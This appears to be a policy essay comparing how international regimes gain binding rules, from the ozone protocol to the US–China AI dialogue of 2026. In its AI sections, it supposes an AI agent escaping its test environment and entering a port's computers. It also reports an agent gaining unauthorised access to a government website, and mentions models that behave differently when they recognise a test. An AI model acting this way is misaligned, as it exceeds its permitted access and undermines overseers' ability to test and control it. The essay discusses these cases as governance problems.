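A resolution that governments adopted alongside the convention mattered more. An earlier working group had failed to write a protocol on CFCs, and the resolution asked UNEP to convene another. It also called for a workshop on future CFC use and the cost of controls, and authorised a diplomatic conference "if possible in 1987". When the talks resumed, a UNEP official told delegates that UNEP's scientific committee on ozone had met three times in the past year and that there had also been economic workshops. Delegates could therefore negotiate limits using a common set of estimates.

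Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, thought this was critical. In UNEP's *Proceedings of the International Workshop on the Ozone Treaties and Their Influence* (1995), he credited the convention with drawing unprecedented scientific attention to ozone, and said that scientists from countries with opposed positions had come to agree on the data. But he was speaking at the convention's tenth anniversary about a regime he had helped build.

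Other pressures were also strong. In May 1985, two months after the signing, British scientists reported severe ozone losses over Antarctica. They had been taking measurements there since the 1950s, so the discovery did not result from the convention. World CFC production had started growing again after 1982, and a major assessment by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization found that growth of even 3% a year, which would double output in about 23 years, would probably cause dangerous damage.

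Producers changed their position as well. De Burca and colleagues explain that DuPont, the American chemical company, had stopped developing substitutes in 1981 because they were not commercially viable, but a binding limit on CFCs would create a market for them. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, adds that American firms expected strict rules at home in any case and wanted their foreign competitors to face the same ones. Foreign governments had to consider that the United States might restrict trade on its own if there were no treaty. The protocol then made staying out expensive by tightly restricting trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that did not join. Negotiators later disagreed about whether these restrictions were meant mainly to attract members or to stop factories from moving abroad.

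DeSombre argues that governments got a stronger agreement, and got it sooner, by starting with a convention than if they had waited until they could agree on limits. This is plausible, since negotiations were already scheduled when the alarming evidence arrived. But governments had set up the first working group without a treaty and could have done so again. The convention probably saved some time. Without the ozone hole, the prospect of substitutes and the American threat, the convention might have remained a research programme.

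### Limits that members can tighten

The protocol's members can speed up the phase-out of a chemical it already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The change binds every member six months after formal notice, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the governments that ratify it. In practice, members have agreed to speed up phase-outs by consensus, but a government that holds out knows the others could outvote it, which they could not do at the WTO.

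Poor countries got more time to comply, and a fund paid for by rich countries covered their agreed extra costs. At its third meeting, the fund's executive committee rejected all the work programmes that the implementing agencies had submitted, because the programmes were confusing and overlapped.

DeSombre warns against treating the regime as a general model. The chemicals had a limited range of uses. Some of the firms that made them also invented the substitutes, so they could profit from a ban, as firms in few other industries could.

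### Learning from comparison

De Burca and colleagues think the Montreal Protocol succeeded largely because of how its members learned from one another, an approach the paper calls experimentalist governance. It has five features. Anyone with a stake can take part, without a formal hierarchy. The participants agree on a problem and set open-ended goals. People with local knowledge decide how to pursue the goals. They report regularly on the results. Their peers review the results and use them to revise the methods and the goals.

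Under the protocol, committees of experts, mostly from the industries that used the chemicals, looked for ways to do without them. The committee on solvents found that AT&T and a small firm had developed a cleaner for circuit boards from terpenes, a group of chemicals that the big CFC producers had ignored. Experts visiting a factory saw a German soldering machine that reduced the need to clean parts afterwards, and several firms bought it and exchanged reports on how to improve it. A country could ask for an exemption for an "essential" use, but a committee that refused one had to explain how to manage without the chemical.

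However, the firms were learning under a ban, and without an exemption they would lose their CFCs even if they found no substitute. De Burca and colleagues call this kind of threat a "penalty default", an outcome bad enough that everyone prefers to cooperate. Their example of tuna fishing in the eastern Pacific also involved such a threat. Crews were drowning dolphins in their nets, and a 1972 American law banned imports of fish from fleets that killed more marine mammals than American standards allowed. From 1976, an international commission put observers on the boats, who identified dangerous practices and helped find safer ones. Their third example, the UN disabilities convention, had no such threat, and they credit it more cautiously with "a degree of effectiveness".

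They also describe two failures. By the mid-1990s the International Labour Organization had many detailed conventions and an annual expert review, but governments typically ignored the experts' reports. The organization's leaders tried to bring in outside groups and replace some of the detail with core standards, but employers and trade unions, which could each veto changes, blocked the reform. Poor countries' anti-poverty plans, which the IMF and the World Bank reviewed, failed because officials at the two institutions were already sure of the answer, so nobody had much reason to learn from local experience.

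De Burca and colleagues call these cases "pseudo-experimentalist" and say that their failure should not count against the theory. This risks circularity, since a theory can't fail if every failure is classed as something else. They do give independent reasons for excluding the cases, such as the vetoes, but they offer their conditions for success as hypotheses and have not tested them.

### What a court can add

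The dolphin dispute also shows how courts can develop a rule. In 1991 a GATT panel rejected the United States' claim that it could restrict tuna imports because of how foreigners caught the fish. De Burca and colleagues write that the WTO's appeals body in effect reversed this in 1998, in a case about shrimp nets that trapped sea turtles. It accepted that a country could restrict imports to protect turtles, but ruled against the United States for applying its restrictions unfairly. The United States had negotiated seriously with some shrimp exporters but not with the countries that complained. In 2001 the judges approved the revised restrictions because the United States had seriously tried to negotiate with everyone, though it had not reached an agreement.

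The treaty prohibited "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination", and the judges inferred from this that a government should try to negotiate before it acts alone, although the treaty did not mention negotiating first. A court needs some text of this kind to interpret, and the Oslo Convention had none on tariff levels.

### Persuasion in the ASEAN Regional Forum

Governments may also change their policies because other governments persuade them. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston looked for evidence of this in *Social States* (2008), a study of China's behaviour in international institutions between 1980 and 2000. His best case was the ASEAN Regional Forum, where Southeast Asian countries have discussed security with China, the United States, Japan, Russia and others since 1994. The forum works by consensus and can't punish anyone, so it comes very close to procedure alone.

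China joined warily because its officials suspected that the United States would dominate the forum or that smaller countries would use it to unite against China over the South China Sea. Johnston interviewed officials and studied Chinese specialists' writings. He found that by the late 1990s, those who dealt with the forum had become noticeably more supportive of multilateral security talks and had begun to argue that countries could make themselves safer together. In 1997 China co-chaired a forum meeting in Beijing on confidence-building measures, such as exchanging information about military exercises.

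Johnston considered whether China was only pretending or had responded to rewards and threats. The forum had few of either to use, and the officials who had the most contact with it had changed their views the most, which suggests that persuasion played a part. But the foreign ministry may have given the work to people who already liked the idea. China was also trying to reassure its neighbours at the time, so its government might have become more cooperative even without the forum.

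More importantly, the people who changed their minds were a small group who didn't command the navy, and what they learned did not determine China's policy on its most important disputes. From late 2013 China built artificial islands on reefs that its neighbours also claimed, and in 2016 it rejected an international tribunal's ruling against its claims. These events came long after the period Johnston studied, so they don't refute him, but they suggest that the effect was either narrow or temporary. The forum still meets, but it has made little progress on the move from confidence-building to preventing conflicts that its members planned in 1995.

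### Reviewing the Helsinki principles

Persuasion had a stronger basis in Europe. In August 1975, 35 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Helsinki Final Act. It was not legally binding, but it set out ten principles and provided for meetings to review how governments were carrying them out. Rodrik and Walt cite its principles against changing borders by force and interfering in other states' internal affairs as examples of the prohibitions they have in mind. Another principle was respect for human rights, which Soviet leaders accepted partly because they wanted recognition of Europe's post-war borders.

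The review meetings began in Belgrade in 1977. Western delegates, above all the Americans, accused the Soviet bloc of breaking the human rights principle and named people it had imprisoned. Soviet delegates cited the principle of non-intervention in response. The meeting ended with a short document with almost no substance. Meanwhile Yuri Orlov, a physicist who had founded a group in Moscow to monitor the Final Act, was in prison, and by 1982 the authorities had forced the group to disband. For its first ten years, the review did little to stop repression, and it may have given the authorities a list of dissidents to arrest.

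The review procedure, though fairly weak, was more successful on military security, where it led enemies to agree on precise rules. The Final Act had asked governments to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. The second review meeting, in Madrid, led to a conference in Stockholm, which in 1986 agreed on 42 days' notice for exercises with at least 13,000 troops and gave members a right to inspect one another's territory.

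The political scientist Daniel Thomas argues in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the human rights principle also helped bring down communism in Eastern Europe, by giving dissidents a text that their own governments had signed. Charter 77 in Czechoslovakia, for example, based its appeal partly on the Final Act. But the Soviet economy was failing, and Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, had his own reasons for reform. His arrival helps explain why the Soviet Union accepted inspections in 1986 after resisting them for decades. As in the ozone talks, negotiations were already under way when circumstances changed, so governments could quickly agree on rules.

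### Organisations that stop working

Most organisations attract much less attention than these. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) examined 70 international economic organisations between 1948 and 2013 and sorted them into three groups. All 70 aimed at least for free trade among their members.

Gray estimated how much each organisation's members should trade with one another given the size of their economies, the distance between them, and whether they shared a border, a language or a colonial history. Gray then classed an organisation as alive in a given year if it met at least once and its members traded at least that much. It was a "zombie" if it was still active but its members traded less, and dead if the standard yearbook of international organisations left it out or listed it as inactive. About 52% were alive, nearly 38% were zombies and about 10% were dead.

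These figures don't measure how many organisations have lost their effect. Members of a living organisation may trade a lot because of some other agreement. Members of a zombie organisation may trade little because of a war, and might trade even less if the organisation didn't exist. Gray also codes every organisation as alive in the year it was founded, so one that never achieved anything looks as if it had declined.

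Gray attributes the differences largely to staff. Organisations did better if their officials had real authority and worked in cities where people wanted to live. Gray measured a city's appeal by the hardship pay that the US State Department gave its own employees there. The Caribbean Community has its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, where hardship pay was 25% in 2007. A report it commissioned found that it was struggling to fill senior posts. But an organisation's success may partly explain its officials' authority, because Gray measured the authority they had in practice, and governments may give more of it to an organisation that is already working.

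A zombie organization can also become useful later. The Economic Community of West African States, founded in 1975, did little for trade, but in 1990 it turned to security and intervened in Liberia's civil war, and many observers now regard its peacekeeping arrangements as the most effective in Africa. Gray's policy brief *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (2026) argues that stagnation is not necessarily failure, because continued meetings can preserve legal authority and experience until conditions improve. However, conditions may not improve. The Arab Maghreb Union held its first full meeting in 18 years in 2012, but in 2021 Algeria broke off relations with Morocco, another member.

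Many organisations end before they become zombies. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2021), in *What kills international organisations?*, counts 561 that governments created between 1815 and 2006, of which 216 had ended by 2016, after an average of 23 years. Some expired, merged or stopped meeting, and governments dissolved or replaced others. The death rate was highest in the 1930s and 1940s and also rose around the First World War and the end of the Cold War. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni concludes that outside shocks are a leading immediate cause, and that new organisations, small ones and those without a central structure are the most vulnerable. Security organisations were more than twice as likely to end as technical ones.

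A member's withdrawal can end one organisation but not another. In November 1936 Germany withdrew from the commissions that managed shipping on the Rhine, the Elbe, the Oder and the Danube. The Elbe, Oder and Danube commissions never met again, but the Rhine commission still exists. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, by Borzyskowski and Vabulas, finds that some withdrawals hasten an organisation's end, but that the remaining members may respond with reforms when the dominant power in a region leaves.

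Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's count covers only organisations with a charter and a permanent staff, so it leaves out purely informal consultations. These may well be more fragile, given the finding about central structures, but it is harder to tell when they have ended because they have no office to close.

### Drift without any decision

An organisation can lose its effect while keeping its members and rules, and shocks don't explain this. The political scientist Jacob Hacker studied it in American social policy, and Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen included it in their account of gradual change, *Beyond Continuity* (2005). They call it drift. It happens when the circumstances around a rule change and the people who could update the rule don't do so, with the result that the same text has a different effect.

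The American federal minimum wage is a simple example of drift. It rose to $7.25 an hour in 2009, and Congress then left it there for more than fifteen years while rising prices reduced what it could buy. Hacker's main point is that drift is often political. Opponents who lack the votes to abolish a policy may still be able to block every update and wait for it to become irrelevant.

In an international regime that works by consensus, any member can let a procedure lose its effect by blocking its extension to measures it does not cover. The Oslo Convention's duty to give notice, for example, did not cover import quotas. Under a consensus rule, extending the duty to quotas would require every member's agreement, including that of the governments using them. Those governments could refuse without having to defend weakening the original procedure, which would continue. Drift in the broad sense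 also includes cases where governments simply learn to ignore what they hear at meetings.

The ozone regime had a similar problem. Many firms replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which don't destroy ozone but strongly warm the climate. The protocol could have kept protecting the ozone layer while making global warming worse. In 2016 its members agreed in Kigali to cut these gases too, although a strict reading of the protocol's purpose did not require it.

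### The Concert of Europe

The Concert of Europe is the most famous case of diplomacy by consultation and one of the most disputed. After defeating Napoleon in 1815, Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia promised to meet periodically to discuss their common interests, and France joined them in 1818. Robert Jervis, writing in the same volume as Krasner, called the early Concert the best example of a security regime. He argued that between 1815 and 1823 the great powers did not exploit one another's temporary weaknesses, made more concessions than they had to, and were slow to threaten force.

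The congresses broke down within those eight years. In 1820 Austria, Prussia and Russia claimed a right to intervene against revolutions in other countries. Britain rejected this claim, and in 1823 France invaded Spain to restore the Spanish king's powers despite British objections. The great powers never returned to regular congresses, but they still held conferences on particular crises. At one that began in London in 1830, they agreed that Belgium would be independent and neutral.

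Critics such as the political scientist Korina Kagan think the Concert was largely a myth, and that the balance of power explains the restraint better than any shared norms. The two explanations are hard to separate. All the governments were exhausted after more than twenty years of war, and most feared revolution more than they feared one another. They also had a detailed territorial settlement from 1815 to defend, so they were not relying on consultation alone. The great powers avoided war with one another until 1854, more than thirty years after the last regular congress, which suggests that the meetings were not the main cause of their restraint.

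### What separates the two outcomes

A procedure is more likely to gain rules if governments stand to lose a lot by refusing to agree. The ozone talks, where governments faced trade restrictions if they stayed out, and the tuna case both support this well. In both, the pressure depended on access to the American market, so a group of smaller countries could not easily apply it.

Good evidence also supports having a written principle to review against. Western governments could accuse the Soviet Union of breaking a promise it had signed, and the trade committees' most productive discussions rely on a similar shared standard. China's partners in the ASEAN Regional Forum had nothing so specific to cite. Written rules are not sufficient, however, since many of the labour organisation's conventions have been ignored.

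Substitutes that producers could sell clearly mattered for ozone, since DuPont and others changed their position when they expected a market for them. The evidence that such substitutes are a general condition for procedures to acquire rules is weak, because it comes mainly from one unusual industry.

The evidence that members need a way to update the rules without unanimity is also weak. The ozone regime had such a procedure and flourished, while vetoes blocked reform at the International Labour Organization. But the ozone regime's members agreed on their adjustments anyway, and might have done so even if the rules had required consensus.

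A strong secretariat probably helps an organisation to survive, but there is little evidence that a procedure needs one to gain rules. De Burca and colleagues cite a study of nine international environmental bureaucracies in which the ozone secretariat was by far the smallest, with only six to eight programme officers. They also propose that this kind of learning works only outside high politics, meaning matters that governments control directly and where mistakes are very harmful. If that applied to procedures in general, the Stockholm rules on troop movements would be hard to explain, so there is little evidence for this condition either.

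The idea that rivals will grow closer simply because they keep meeting has the weakest support. The best evidence for it comes from the officials Johnston studied. But the members of the Concert of Europe grew further apart over the four congresses they held between 1818 and 1822.

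## International AI arrangements and what they limit

No agreement between governments caps how capable an AI system may become or specifies when a company must stop training one. Most international arrangements on AI call for members to meet, publish or report. A few contain limits, but either members choose these themselves or the wording is too general to determine whether a particular system is acceptable.

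| Arrangement | What participants undertake | Conduct ruled out | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | Experts publish a yearly assessment, and governments meet to compare policies | None | Nobody reviews individual governments |
| AI summits | Governments sign a voluntary declaration | None | Nobody |
| Seoul commitments | Companies publish the risks they would find intolerable and how they would avoid them | Developing or releasing a model that exceeds the company's own threshold | No official reviewer |
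| Hiroshima reporting framework | Companies answer questions about their safety practices | Only in very general terms | The OECD publishes the answers without grading them |
| Council of Europe convention | Governments protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law in the use of AI, and report on how | Uses that violate these principles, but no named systems | A conference of the parties |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Governments develop a set of rules | Nothing yet | Nobody yet |
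| US–China dialogue and incident channel | The two governments exchange views and set up a way to warn each other | Nothing in the September 2026 texts | Nobody |

Only the weapons talks began before 2023, so most of these arrangements have had little time to succeed or fail.

### The United Nations panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise research on AI's risks, benefits and effects. They are not meant to prescribe policies, and military AI is outside their remit. The Dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, lets governments compare what they are doing. They don't have to notify one another of new policies or answer questions about them, so the Dialogue places fewer demands on them than the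 WTO's committees do.

In February 2026, 117 countries voted to appoint the panel's members. Only the United States, which has the most advanced AI industry, and Paraguay voted against.

It is too early to judge whether the Dialogue, which has met only once, will last, or whether it or the UN panel will change policy. UNEP's scientific work on ozone informed talks on limits, but there are no such talks for the UN panel to inform.

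China wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI, but it has also set up its own organisation. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization began in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. China presented it to developing countries as a way to share AI. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology. If other members agree, the organisation is unlikely to produce many limits.

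### Summits and company thresholds

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and signed a declaration on the risks of the most capable AI models. The United States and China both signed. Further summits followed in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration, but both endorsed the one in New Delhi, as did China and more than eighty other countries and organisations.

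The AI summit series has lasted, but its subject has changed. The Bletchley summit was about safety, while later hosts gave more attention to investment and to spreading the benefits of AI. This change may have weakened the series, but only if the early summits had some effect, which they probably did. Around the time of Bletchley, Britain and the United States announced institutes to test advanced models, and several companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. However, Britain had already set up a task force for this purpose, so it might have done much the same without a summit.

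Bletchley also led to the International AI Safety Report, in which an international group of experts reviews the research. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter aisafetychina, one of China's oldest foreign-policy think tanks cited the report in May 2026 to argue that managing the risks of AI had become a global problem. Specialists in rival countries are at least reading the same evidence. Official cooperation on testing is narrower, since the network of government AI safety institutes that began work in November 2024 did not include China.

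At the Seoul summit, 16 companies made more specific promises, and four others joined later. Each promised to publish thresholds at which the risks from a model would become intolerable. For example, a company might decide that a model must not give a person with basic scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below its threshold.

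This is a substantive limit, but the company writes it, measures its own model against it and can change it later. The arrangement resembles the Paris climate agreement, but without the official review. A company can also keep an easy promise without changing what it does, as players did in the Singapore experiment.

The companies were supposed to publish their thresholds by the Paris summit in February 2025. In December 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies of this kind, all among the 20 signatories. The eight signatories without one included all three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Publication is the easiest part of the promise to check, but it is little evidence of how well the twelve companies follow their policies.

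Some evidence suggests that thresholds affect how companies act. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and stronger filters on questions about weapons, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed one of its thresholds. But Anthropic had published its first policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul commitments, and OpenAI followed that December. The commitments may have had more influence on companies that had no policy at the time, such as Amazon and Nvidia.

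Companies have also loosened their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training whenever it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, partly because its competitors had not promised the same. Each company could make its change on its own by publishing a new document, whereas a government that wants to raise a bound tariff has to negotiate with its trading partners.

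Legislators have made part of the arrangement compulsory. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the European Union asks for something similar under its AI Act. Developers still choose most of the content, but California can now fine them for ignoring what they wrote. The Seoul commitments probably helped make such frameworks normal, although companies that already had them deserve some of the credit.

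### Reporting to the OECD

In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democratic economies, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI, as part of what it called the Hiroshima process. The code lists eleven actions, such as testing models before release and reporting serious incidents. It also tells companies not to build systems that pose "substantial risks" to safety or human rights, but it does not specify how large a risk must be to count as substantial.

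The OECD has collected reports on the code since February 2025. A company answers a long questionnaire about how it identifies risks, secures its models and informs users, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and many Japanese firms. The OECD does not verify the answers or rank the companies.

The WTO secretariat writes its own report on a government under review, but no secretariat does this for a company that reports to the OECD, so the company can leave out whatever embarrasses it. The reports may still help smaller firms see how others organise their testing. But there is little sign so far that filling in the questionnaire has changed any company's decision about a model, and one completed round is not enough to show that companies will keep reporting.

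### A binding convention with discretion built in

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, has produced the only treaty devoted to AI in general. Its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the European Union were among the first to sign. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council members, and had not met that requirement by the end of 2025.

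Once the convention is in force, its parties must make sure that public authorities respect human rights when they use AI, and must give people a way to complain. For private companies, parties can apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures". The convention does not cover national defence, and parties can exempt national security.

The convention requires each party to assess whether it needs a ban or moratorium on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights. Each party decides for itself which uses are incompatible and what to do about them. A government could study facial recognition in public places, conclude that no ban is necessary and still comply.

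The convention still has some substance because it helps to connect older human rights to the new technology. Many of its parties would already be bound by human rights treaties, and a person wrongly refused bail by a court because of a faulty algorithm might have a claim under those treaties. Parties would also have to report on their actions within two years and meet to discuss them, and reviewers would have a standard to judge them by, though a vague one. Nobody can judge the convention's effectiveness until it is in force, and a signature alone is weak evidence that support will last. The United States signed under President Biden, but the Trump administration has shown little interest in ratifying it.

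### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

The talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, have lasted much longer than the other arrangements. Members of a 1980 convention on conventional weapons, which works through separate protocols, decided in 2013 to discuss the subject under that convention. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, including one that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, but the principles don't prohibit anything specific.

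In November 2026, governments agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

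These talks have persisted but have shown little effect. Armies have kept developing and using more autonomous drones, most visibly in Ukraine. The talks may have made some governments more careful, but these are probably the ones that already wanted rules.

Procedure can produce limits. In 1995 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned lasers designed to blind people, before armies had used them widely. But members decide by consensus, so a country that relies on a weapon can block rules against it. When the convention produced only weak rules on landmines, Canada and other governments negotiated a complete ban outside it in 1997. The United States, Russia and China did not join the ban. In two years, supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons may face the same choice between weak rules and a stricter treaty without major military powers.

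### The United States and China, from Geneva to Beijing

The channel between the United States and China is the closest thing to a procedure-only regime among the leading AI powers. It lapsed after its first meeting, held in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame a mismatch between the delegations. The United States sent technical experts under two senior officials, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion moved on to politics and trade. The mismatch may explain why the meeting went badly, but it doesn't explain why the governments waited two years to try again.

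Later in 2024 President Biden and President Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. aisafetychina credits the Geneva talks with this result, but MacCarthy and Schonander think each government already considered human control wise for its own reasons, and that the two negotiated only when and where to say so.

The United States had announced much the same policy in 2022, so the statement required little or nothing new of it. China had not said so publicly before, and other governments can now cite the statement if China appears to change course. But nobody outside the two governments can tell whether either would otherwise have given AI more control over nuclear weapons.

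The subject became more urgent in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic kept the model from the public but gave selected organisations, none of them Chinese, access to protect their systems. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute explains in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials were sceptical of Mythos at first, but later began to worry that American firms could keep such tools to themselves while Chinese networks stayed exposed. This worry gave China its own reason to discuss misuse and cyberattacks.

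Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announced afterwards that they had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state actors, and thought talks could begin within four to eight weeks. But the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit, which covers aircraft, beef and poultry, does not mention AI.

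Eight weeks later, Chow (2026) found in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the governments had announced few details. Reuters later reported that they had never formalised the dialogue. May 2026 therefore should not count as the start of a working regime, though both governments spoke of it as an achievement.

### The September agreement

Four months after the Beijing summit, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, met in New York, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first session of an AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The ministry placed the dialogue under the existing economic and trade consultations, which the same two men lead.

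Trade negotiators can reach their presidents quickly, which the Geneva delegations perhaps could not do. But MacCarthy and Schonander had urged the governments to keep AI safety separate from export controls and other bargaining. Because the same officials handle tariffs, chips and AI, either government may be tempted to cancel an AI session in protest over something else.

On 25 and 26 September, the American and Chinese governments published nearly identical descriptions of their agreement. They would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next exchange in or before November, and set up a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The American text refers to a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese text to an "AI" dialogue. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like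 the new name. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry replied only that it respected the American wording.

The two governments also disagree about whether the talks should lead to something larger. On the day of the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Hours later, standing beside him, Xi called for AI to remain under human control at all times. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, then warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). He feared that the dialogue would acquire rules, as the ozone convention did. But a Chinese spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI and repeated that the UN should have a central role (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US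 AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

### When to use the hotline

The incident channel is the most practical part of the agreement, but the two governments have not explained how it will work. It is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, but a government can interpret that phrase as it likes.

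Suppose an AI agent from a Chinese laboratory escapes its test environment and enters the computers of an American port. If the laboratory notices first, Chinese officials could warn the Americans, who might otherwise take the intrusion for an attack. But a warning would reveal a security failure and perhaps what the model can do. Unless the two governments have agreed in advance that such incidents must be reported, the officials can decide that this one doesn't need to be.

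In June 2026 an agent from OpenAI gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website. The US–China channel would not have covered that incident, but a similar one could easily involve the two countries. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University had warned in May that one government could mistake a malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack by the other.

The channel may not be working yet. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent still spoke of establishing it. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, was more cautious the same day. IANS reports that he described technical-level conversations in which each side had heard the other's views, called them a "work in progress" and had nothing to announce. Both statements can be true,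 since a dialogue can exist without having produced anything, but Bessent's listeners could easily have expected more than Rubio described.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries had objected. The presidents still discussed AI, which is a mildly encouraging sign that the channel will last. But they had other reasons to meet, and it is unclear whether the dialogue's second session, due in November, took place separately from the summit.

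The next day Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that the White House gave no details of what the guardrails would contain, how they would apply or when the governments would negotiate them. The announcement was still a change for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China overtake the United States.

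Xi's own words were less specific. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for more communication and coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. These remarks are compatible with joint guardrails but do not announce any. The newspaper's later account, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), attributes the talk of joint safeguards to Trump.

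In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent describes an agreement that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, which would be a severe substantive limit. In the same interview, he also describes it as a rule that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Under that version, a general could order an attack and let drones choose every target. The broader version would seem to forbid this, unless the general's order counts as enough human involvement.

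Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. Even the narrower version could be useful if officials wrote it down, because each government could then ask the other how it was complying. Without a written text, they could not be sure they were asking about the same rule.

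It is too early to say whether the 2026 channel will last. The two governments have confirmed one session, as many as their predecessors held in 2024. The presidents' personal interest makes this attempt look stronger, but that interest could disappear quickly. No public evidence yet shows that either country has changed how it builds, tests or uses AI because of the talks, although two months is little time for such a change.

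### Is it worth talking without limits?

Some former American officials think the talks are useful even if they never produce an agreement. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an audience in July that talking is how the United States learns where China is going with AI and what has succeeded or failed. In Chow's report, Chu calls this self-preservation. She argues that a government that stops talking loses a chance to understand the other side's weakness, "much less how to exploit it".

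Better information is a benefit, as in the bargaining models, but Chu's last point also gives China a good reason to say little. If each delegation comes mainly to find the other's weaknesses, both will prepare presentations that reveal little, and neither will learn much.

MacCarthy and Schonander offer a better answer to this problem, in which specialists exchange methods for testing and controlling models but neither government makes its own safety measures depend on the other's. They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. A laboratory that learns how to stop an agent from escaping has a reason to use the method whatever its competitors do, because it doesn't want its own agent to escape. In October, China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported two of Sheehan's examples: evaluating the risk of losing control of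 a model, and testing models that may behave differently when they recognise a test.

The lack of limits matters less for problems like these than for those where safety is expensive or slow. A laboratory that would lose six months by adding a safeguard may well want assurance that its rivals will add it too, and it can't get that from a presentation about best practice. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to aim for agreements that would constrain China's development of AI and, to a lesser extent, American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, wants the governments to define red lines for uses such as autonomous military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander think both are asking for too much before the governments trust each other.

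James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, also doubts that arms control is the right model for now. He argues that the two governments see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. This is a good reason to begin with technical exchanges and to make them produce data. If the specialists never agree on how to measure a dangerous capability, negotiators will be no better prepared in five years than they are today.

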